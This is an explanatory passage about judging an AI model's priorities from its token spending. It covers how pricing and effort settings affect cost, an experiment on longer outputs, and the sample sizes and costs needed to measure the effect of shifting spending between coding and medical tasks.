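Spending also doesn't always reflect a decision by the model. The customer may have chosen a high effort setting, or the supplier may have changed its prices. When Anthropic lowered its token prices between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the cost of a 10,000-token answer fell from 50 cents to 40.

More tokens don't always mean more care. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models given an appeal for effort wrote longer texts, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. Incident reports grew by about 66 words, but they also described the damage more specifically and contained more concrete proposals. The reports did improve somewhat, but a word count alone couldn't have shown that.

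To infer priorities from spending, the evaluator has to change the spending and measure the effect. In the earlier example, the split of 70 to 10 was wrong because moving 10 cents from coding to medicine gained six points in medicine and lost only one in coding. If the move had gained one point and lost one, the same split would have been fine, provided a success is worth the same in both slices.

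The change on coding jobs is much more expensive to measure than the change on medical questions. If the success rate on medical questions rises from 80% to 86%, about 300 questions at each spending level are enough to estimate the change to within six points. If the success rate on coding jobs falls from 90% to 89%, estimating the change to within one point takes about 7,200 jobs at each level. At 70 cents per job at one level and 60 cents at the other, those jobs would cost more than $9,000, though running the same jobs at both levels would usually reduce the number needed.
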